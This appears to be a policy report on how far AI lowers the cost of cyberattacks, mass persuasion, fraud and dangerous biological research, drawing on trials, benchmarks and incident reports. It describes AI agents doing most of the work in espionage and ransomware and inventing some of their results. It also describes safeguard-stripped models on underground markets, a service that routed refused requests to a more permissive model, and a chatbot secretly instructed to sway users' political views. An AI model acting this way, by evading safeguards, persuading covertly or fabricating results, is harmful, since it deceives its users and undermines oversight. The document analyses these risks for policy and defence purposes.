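In the first well-documented case, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a group used the company's coding agent for espionage against about thirty organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people made a few key decisions. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the group had to check the agent's work because it invented some of its results.

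In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* described JadePuffer, a ransomware attack, meaning one in which a criminal blocks access to a victim's data and demands payment. According to the security company Sysdig, one hacker used AI agents to do most of the work, including negotiating with the victim. An analyst at another security company, Expel, said the AI may have invented the payment address, in which case the attacker could not have collected any ransom. The attack also left the victim's data unrecoverable, which gives a victim little reason to pay. Cheap AI labour therefore did harm here whether or not the attacker made money.

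Axios also reported on a lone hacker who used AI to carry out in 72 hours an attack that would normally have taken weeks. A Sysdig executive said attackers were going after targets they might once have left alone, as the break-even model of cybercrime predicts. This is only early evidence, because it comes from a few cases reported by companies that sell protection against such attacks.

Expel's analyst thinks criminals still use Claude and ChatGPT more than open models, which need more expertise and computing power. If he is right, refusals and account bans can still prevent some crime. But underground markets already sell versions of leading models with their safeguards bypassed.

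The largest theft of 2026 involved AI in a different way. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's account, described in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026), the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and took control of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

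Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more emphasis on the attackers' use of AI. He told the Oxford Union that cryptocurrency businesses suffer three or four hacks a day and that AI is helping the attackers, according to *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026). That may be true of the industry, but the number of hacks does not show how many depended on AI. Segal's explanation also fits this theft better. A government with skilled hackers and months to prepare already had enough labour, so it gained little from cheaper labour, but Binance's AI tool gave it another way in.

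### Why slow repairs favour attackers

AI can help defenders only if they use it and act on what it finds. AISI tried several AI methods on its own systems and found a serious flaw, since repaired, that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used under £1,000 of AI. But AISI's most experienced engineers had to spend time separating important reports from false alarms, so the work cost far more than the AI bill.

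*Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report from the think tank CNAS, explains that running the most capable AI is expensive, and that a defender has to cover everything while an attacker can choose a few places to look. If checking one system cost £150, a company with 1,000 systems would spend £150,000 to check them all, while an attacker could try ten of them for £1,500.

This disadvantage is smaller for software that many companies use. Its maker can pay for one thorough check and send the fixes to every customer, so the cost per customer is low. Companies with old programs written only for them each have to find and fix the flaws themselves.

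A software fix, even a free one, doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it. Murphy and Stone point out that Microsoft had released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017. At Equifax, staff installed an urgent fix on most machines within days but missed one old application. Intruders got in through it two months later and went unnoticed for another 76 days. An audit had told the company years earlier that it needed automatic updates and a complete list of its machines, but managers had not acted on this. An AI system that found the flaw again would not have helped much, because Equifax already had the fix.

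Attackers now leave companies much less time to install fixes. The average gap between the announcement of a flaw and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026, according to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A two-week deadline for installing updates is now far too slow, and most British businesses lacked even that. The gap had presumably begun to shrink before AI could write attack programs, so AI can't be responsible for all of the fall.

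Small firms are also less protected by the shortage of skilled attackers, which Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls "attacker scarcity". If an expert attack costs a few hundred pounds in computing, even a firm with 50 employees is worth attacking for a modest ransom.

Murphy and Stone suspect that many firms will spend more on security only after an attack has hurt them, partly because customers bear much of the cost of stolen data. This is a weakness in relying on resilience alone. A government can advise firms to install updates within hours, as the NCSC has, but the firms that most need this advice have ignored much less demanding advice. Rules that made firms pay for their customers' losses would give them a stronger reason to improve their security.

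### Giving defenders the first use

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Surnow reports that only about fifty organisations responsible for critical infrastructure could use it for the first two months, and that the number later rose to about 200. In June the company launched Mythos 5 for selected defenders and software providers through the Project Glasswing programme. It also released Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, for general use, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

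Giving defenders the model first has no good nuclear equivalent. A model that finds flaws can help defenders remove them before criminals have anything as good, but giving a city's defenders plutonium first would not make the city safer. Anthropic says that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of the release, and that large technology companies found previously unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before. Split equally among fifty organisations, that is 200 flaws each, or about a month's work for ten engineers if each repair takes one engineer a day (an invented figure). Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

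Smaller and foreign companies had little direct access. They still benefit when a participant repairs software they use, but that doesn't help if the flaw is in their own programs. Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan such customers' systems without giving them access to the model. This seems better than choosing between open access and none, although the customers would have to let an outsider search their networks. Security researchers have also complained that the safeguards on public models make them nearly useless for defensive work.

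Restriction can also fail through theft or leaks, and Surnow notes reports of unauthorised use of Mythos. The longer-lasting problem is that other developers catch up. British and American government testers reported on 23 July that the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and finished once in ten attempts. Their report came about three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models, which finished six or seven times in ten, and it did much worse at writing programs that exploit newly discovered flaws.

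So restricted release gave defenders at least a few months to prepare, and longer for the most difficult attacks. A large software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a firm as slow to patch as Equifax was would still be exposed afterwards.

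## How much cheaper has AI made mass persuasion?

The cost of persuasion is harder to estimate than the cost of hacking because a message has no effect until someone gives it their attention. AI can now write the message and answer the reader's objections for a few cents. Whether this makes it cheap to change people's minds depends on how much of the earlier cost came from writing.

### Earlier fears about propaganda

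In the 1930s many Americans feared that radio would let a demagogue win over the country. During the 1940 presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed 600 people in an Ohio county every month to study political persuasion. Only about 8% switched from one party to the other, and most people listened mainly to the side they already supported.

Radio was more powerful when one side controlled it. Economists who compared German districts with good and poor reception found that radio lowered the Nazi vote while the Weimar government ran the news, and raised it after Hitler became chancellor in 1933 and took over the broadcasts. Anti-Semitic programmes worked best where anti-Semitism had a long history, and backfired where it did not.

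Targeted online advertising caused similar alarm in the 2010s. Scientific American describes experiments on more than 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to the viewer's personality got 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases. But few people buy anything after seeing an online advertisement. If, hypothetically, two in 10,000 viewers normally do, a 50% increase adds one sale per 10,000 viewers.

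Election campaigns have found it even harder to change people's minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40 field experiments and found that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Nine new experiments gave the same average. *Mother Jones* pointed out that advertising a few months before an election seemed to work, but that the effect wore off by Election Day.

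In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how one group, Working America, did much better by running early experiments to find out which voters would respond and then concentrating on them. In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls and intuition.

### Chatbots against advertisements and people

Conversations with AI have had much larger immediate effects, though in very different conditions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. On average, a persuasive conversation moved participants' agreement with a statement by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than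 a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to one of them, GPT-4o, remained.

The models persuaded best when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence, but they also made more mistakes. With this instruction, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI designed purely to persuade would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors themselves may not have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but did not persuade people any better.

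Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments on real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot. Effects were larger for a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

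Newer models also do better than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that talking to a model raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Earlier experiments with older models found no clear difference. But the video lasted only 30–60 seconds, so some of the gap may come from the extra time people spent talking to the model.

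*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. Both argued by text, and the people could win cash prizes.

| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
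| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13–14 |

AI's main advantage was speed. It sent messages of almost 300 words within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as canvassers from a firm that had collected for the same charity for years. But five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

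### The cost of changing one person's mind

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what a campaign would pay for each person it persuaded. In their first experiment, a video and a chatbot each raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points, or one person in 20, when measured a month later.

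A YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip costs a campaign about $50 per 1,000 viewings, or 5 cents each. People pay less attention at home than in an experiment, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of the effect would survive. Each viewing then persuades 0.0005 people on average:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per person persuaded

To find people willing to talk to a chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations. Each therefore cost $3.63 to arrange, plus about 5 cents for the AI:

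$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74 per person persuaded

Paying people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site lowered it to $48.

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers cut the advertisement's effect to 1% and left the chatbot's unchanged. To be cautious, they chose 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%.

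| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Advertisement, per person persuaded | Chatbot, per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |

Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is paying attention, so the chatbot's effect should shrink less than the advertisement's. But if the median expert is right about advertisements, a chatbot would have to persuade about half the people it talked to in order to match them on cost. Even the 2026 models persuade far fewer. "Persuaded" here also means agreeing with a policy in a survey, which is much easier to achieve than changing a vote for president.

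AI cuts the total cost of persuasion much less than it cuts the cost of writing. In the 2026 comparison, ordinary members of the public earned £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost £2.80, or roughly $3.70. An AI conversation costs 5 cents, which is about 75 times cheaper. But finding each listener adds $3.63 in both cases, so the full cost of a conversation falls only from about $7.30 to $3.68. AI was also almost three times as persuasive as these people, so the cost of moving opinion by one point falls about fivefold.

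### Why attention is the limiting cost

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* argues that the work of profiling people and writing to each one separately has limited targeted persuasion, and that AI may remove that limit.

Tailoring the message seems to add little, however. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger British experiments of 2025, personalisation never added more than one point. Conversation helped, but it takes several minutes of someone's time. When a Meta advertisement offered $1 for a conversation, fewer than 1% of the people who saw it wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

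The owner of a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy attention, because people come to it every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether such a company could change its users' political views in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

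Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation (0.36). The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is too small to distinguish from chance.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Users who saw more mentions were no more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Some users still noticed what the chatbot was doing, and on average the group rated it as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

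This is good evidence that secretly changing a chatbot's instructions would not swing many votes in a couple of months. A determined company could train the model to persuade, make it raise politics more often, or keep the effort going for years, though the first two would make the company easier to catch. A shift of 1 percentage point can decide a close election, but rival campaigns can use AI too, which would cancel some of the effect.

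In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon expects AI to do more damage by slowly eroding trust in institutions than by changing election results. The experiments support him on elections but did not measure trust.

### Fraud needs only a few victims

To change a result, a campaign has to persuade thousands of people, whereas a swindler can make a living from a few. Suppose, with invented figures, that one recipient in 1,000 loses $500 to the swindler. If researching and writing each message takes $5 of someone's time, the swindler spends $5,000 per victim and loses money. At 5 cents a message, the cost is $50 and the profit is $450. The swindler also doesn't have to pay for attention, since most people look at their email.

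For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent test emails to 101 people and counted how many clicked a link.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

The AI searched the web for information about each person and found accurate, useful material in 88% of cases. The researchers estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when there are many targets. A year earlier, AI had needed human help to match experts.

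The trial had only about 25 people in each group, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 75%. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them less suspicious, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than handing over money. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The result therefore shows that automated tailoring can match one good general email, but not that AI writes as well as an expert who studies each victim.

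The scam compounds of South-East Asia, where gangs force people to spend weeks befriending victims online, are stronger evidence that the need for labour has limited fraud. In 2023 the UN estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be trapped in this work. AI could do much of the chatting, which would let gangs approach many more people.

Official figures do not yet show how much AI has added to fraud. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023, but they had already reached that level in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The counts also leave out the many victims who never report a fraud.

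AI can also help to block these emails. Heiding and colleagues found that one 2024 model caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen emails are too few to give a reliable rate of false alarms, since a filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in 20 would still have a 40% chance of flagging none of the 18.

The marginal-cost argument is therefore much stronger for fraud than for politics. AI removes a large part of scammers' costs, though they still have to collect and launder the money. Political campaigns still have to pay for voters' attention, and AI may raise the price of that attention if more campaigns compete for it.

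### Could any weapons control work on speech?

AI persuasion doesn't depend on a scarce material like plutonium that governments could control. In the 2025 British experiments, a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o after the researchers added a second model to choose its best replies. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI could have cut off access to it. But open-weight models have since become good enough to choose the replies, so the method no longer requires a model that a company can withdraw.

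Inspectors would also struggle to separate harmful from useful persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Labeling chatbots as AI may not protect people much either. In the first of the 2025 cost experiments, a chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human.

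Checking a public chatbot for hidden bias is easier than inspecting a data centre. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly ask it the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. They would not need the company's secrets and often would not need its permission. Such audits could catch a large provider, but not a gang running its own model.

The closest biological counterpart is the screening of DNA orders, because telephone companies and advertising platforms can also check customers who want to reach many people. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The man who made the recording said it cost $1. Federal regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million and confirmed that callers need consent to use AI voices. The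 telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. Like DNA screening, customer checks work only if most carriers do them.

Vargiu and Nai expect that campaign rules will need to limit political outreach by AI and require disclosure of what companies train their models to do. In the United States, the First Amendment would restrict such limits. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material.

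Nuclear secrecy also conflicted with free speech. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Readers who learned how the bomb worked still lacked the plutonium to build one. Political speech needs no such scarce material to have its effect, so a government that wants to stop it has to restrict the speech itself or the means of sending it.

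Fraud is easier to regulate because free speech laws don't protect lying to take someone's money. Governments can also act when the money moves. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. This gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, whether a person or an AI wrote the scam message.

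## How much has AI helped people do dangerous research?

AI's contribution to harmful research is harder to measure than its contribution to hacking or persuasion, because a dangerous experiment also requires a laboratory, materials and somebody who can do the work. It can also be hard to tell what research is for. Someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon may both want to know how a virus evades the immune system, and an AI system that can help one can usually help the other.

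AI's ability to do original research improved very quickly in 2026. In August, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik 2026) credited AI with improving the known bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Biology may not keep up because, as Zitnik explains, a computer can check a mathematical result at almost no cost, while each biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

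### Tests of what models know

In 2025, SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must include all the true ones and none of the false ones. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Virologists, who could look things up but not ask AI or a colleague, averaged about 22%. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties.

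Models now do so well on these tests that it is hard to tell from the scores which one is best. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for 13 models on a similar test about human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts, and only one percentage point separated the top five.

Experts wrote these questions, but a beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask. A good score also doesn't show that a model can carry out a long project. *ABC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to real research by giving AI agents tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or beat experts at these too. But a computer can finish most of these tasks by itself.

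### Novices working on a computer

Uplift trials measure how much better people do with AI than with the tools they had before. In early 2024 RAND and OpenAI each tested whether a chatbot helped people plan parts of a biological attack on paper, and neither found a statistically significant benefit.

Later models helped much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, which was higher than the experts' score.

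Novices' accuracy in the study rose a little more than threefold with AI. The study's headline figure, that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. AI made no clear difference on the one long virology design task, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. Some participants evidently ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. Similarly, in RAND's hacking experiments, an agent working alone finished attacks that people with a chatbot could not. A user's lack of skill may therefore soon stop mattering for biology done on a computer.

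Zhang and colleagues also report that 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This doesn't justify their conclusion that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse, because some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and at least one of the tests excluded the openly hazardous questions that a model would be most likely to refuse.

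### The laboratory trial

The best evidence about hands-on lab work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus involved is not known to cause disease.

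All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught them the techniques, so they had to work out what to do and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
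|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

So AI did not help people complete the core tasks, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main outcome. It did seem to help with parts of the work. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached each of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, except one. The time saved was statistically significant, and so was the difference in success rates for growing cells among people who attended regularly. No other difference in success rates for a single task was significant. The researchers made many comparisons, so chance could explain either significant result.

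The trial also had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, because so few people finished them in either group. The researchers had expected about 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a tenfold benefit from mid-2025 models, but it is compatible with a twofold one.

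Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle a flask, which a written answer can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

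### Unpractised hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It found that bad advice also contributed to the trial's result, which many people had taken as proof that practised skill was still the main barrier.

Sixty of the participants with AI requested materials for joining pieces of DNA. According to the original records, 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 of those succeeded. On closer inspection, many of the 56 had also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones, so poor laboratory skill may explain fewer of the failures than it first seemed to.

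| Participants with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 21% of the 56 people succeeded, but the rate was 41% among those whose plan could have worked. A computer can work out which pieces to choose, but the 2025 models often got this wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

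If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been more careful in the lab. The analysis also covers only one task in detail, and the newer models did not have to guide anyone through the lab work. Still, it weakens the case that the trial found a lasting limit on AI's usefulness, because part of what looked like missing practical skill was a reasoning error that newer models can avoid.

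### Is practised skill still scarce?

People who think knowledge tests overstate the danger point out that groups with money and scientific training, such as Aum Shinrikyo, failed because they lacked tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that some tacit skills are much harder to learn than others. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, estimate how long each skill takes to learn.

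| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Solving problems that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest way to cause harm needs only basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international genetic engineering competition every year.

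The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this task to depend heavily on personal teaching. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks, even though they worked in a well-equipped laboratory and were given the materials.

The number of biology graduates is also a problem for Jia and colleagues' argument. If basic skills were enough and hundreds of thousands of people had them, AI that taught those skills to beginners would not greatly increase the number of capable people. Biological attacks would have to be rare for some other reason, such as a lack of willing people, trouble getting materials, or a need for harder skills. AI would then matter most if it supplied expert judgement to people who already had laboratory experience.

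Some evidence suggests that trained people gain more from AI than untrained people do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that users with university-level training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In 2026, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on planning tasks. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those without it averaged 0.37, though none of the plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with experienced people, who would be the more realistic threat.

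The models of late 2026 still have clear weaknesses in experimental work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research projects and had them choose the next experiment. The best performers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and when given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Laboratories don't always choose the best experiment, so a low score may partly reflect reasonable disagreement. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a similar pattern among working scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it with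 laboratory work.

Robots could eventually do the hands-on lab work, so the user would need no practice at it. In a laboratory test for *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote and ran a procedure that joined pieces of DNA on a robot. But this was a single, fairly routine operation, and somebody had to buy, stock and maintain the robot. An attacker without one would have to rent time on somebody else's, and the owner could check the customer and the order.

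### How AI companies responded

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, including filters to block dangerous answers and better protection of the model weights. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help novices make known weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. Zhang and colleagues mention that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to the decision. A month later OpenAI said it expected some successors of o3 to reach its "high" level of biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, GPT-6 Astra is now at that level but not at the higher one for creating new threats.

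The companies have since shifted their concern from novices towards experts. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. These are Anthropic's own assessments, based largely on tests outside the laboratory.

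The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, is similarly cautious. It says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also says it is hard to tell how much material barriers still hold attackers back. The report came out in February 2026, before Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

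Stricter safeguards can slow medical research. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic admitted in August that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The harm is hard to see, as it was with nuclear reactors that were never built, because patients who might have benefited from faster research will never know it.

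Filters are also unreliable at telling good purposes from bad ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists, several of them with links to state programmes, used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. In one case, a service that hid its users' location was redesigned so that any request Claude would refuse went to another company's more permissive model. In another, the filters confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which limited the help available. Two projects on toxins went mostly unblocked because they looked like drug research, which they may well have been.

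Inspectors faced the same problem with Biopreparat, which also did work that could pass for medicine. To address it, Anthropic offers its strongest biology capabilities only to users it has vetted. Access then depends on who the user is rather than on each request, which should help legitimate scientists in countries that Anthropic serves. Vetting would be less effective against a government that employs respectable scientists, and it would not stop someone using a downloaded model.

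### What happens to controls on materials

Controls on bomb material work even if everyone knows how to build a bomb. If biological attackers mainly lack materials and equipment, similar controls will stay useful however good AI becomes. If they mainly lack skill, controls on materials have looked more effective than they were, because many people who got past them would have failed anyway. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had the means to try several times, but its biological weapons did not work.

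The laboratory trial tested only skill, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so it cannot settle which barrier matters more. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to think both matter. They predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. That is a serious increase, but much less than fivefold, which suggests they expect other obstacles to remain or other causes of outbreaks, such as accidents, to make up much of the risk.

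When attackers must get past two barriers, weakening one means the other has to stop more of them to keep the risk the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that one would-be attacker in 20 can learn the skills and, independently, one in ten can get the materials unnoticed. Then one in 200 can do both. If AI lets half of all would-be attackers learn the skills, one in 20 can do both. To restore the original risk, suppliers would have to stop 99 out of 100 would-be attackers instead of nine out of ten.

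Keeping dangerous materials from people who would misuse them would be much harder for biological suppliers than for nuclear ones. Living material can multiply, so a single failure may give someone all they need, and most laboratory equipment has so many ordinary uses that governments could not ration it like plutonium. Orders for DNA and for time in automated laboratories are easier to check, since a seller handles each one. Gaps in DNA screening matter more as AI improves, because fewer of the people who get past the screening will fail for lack of skill.
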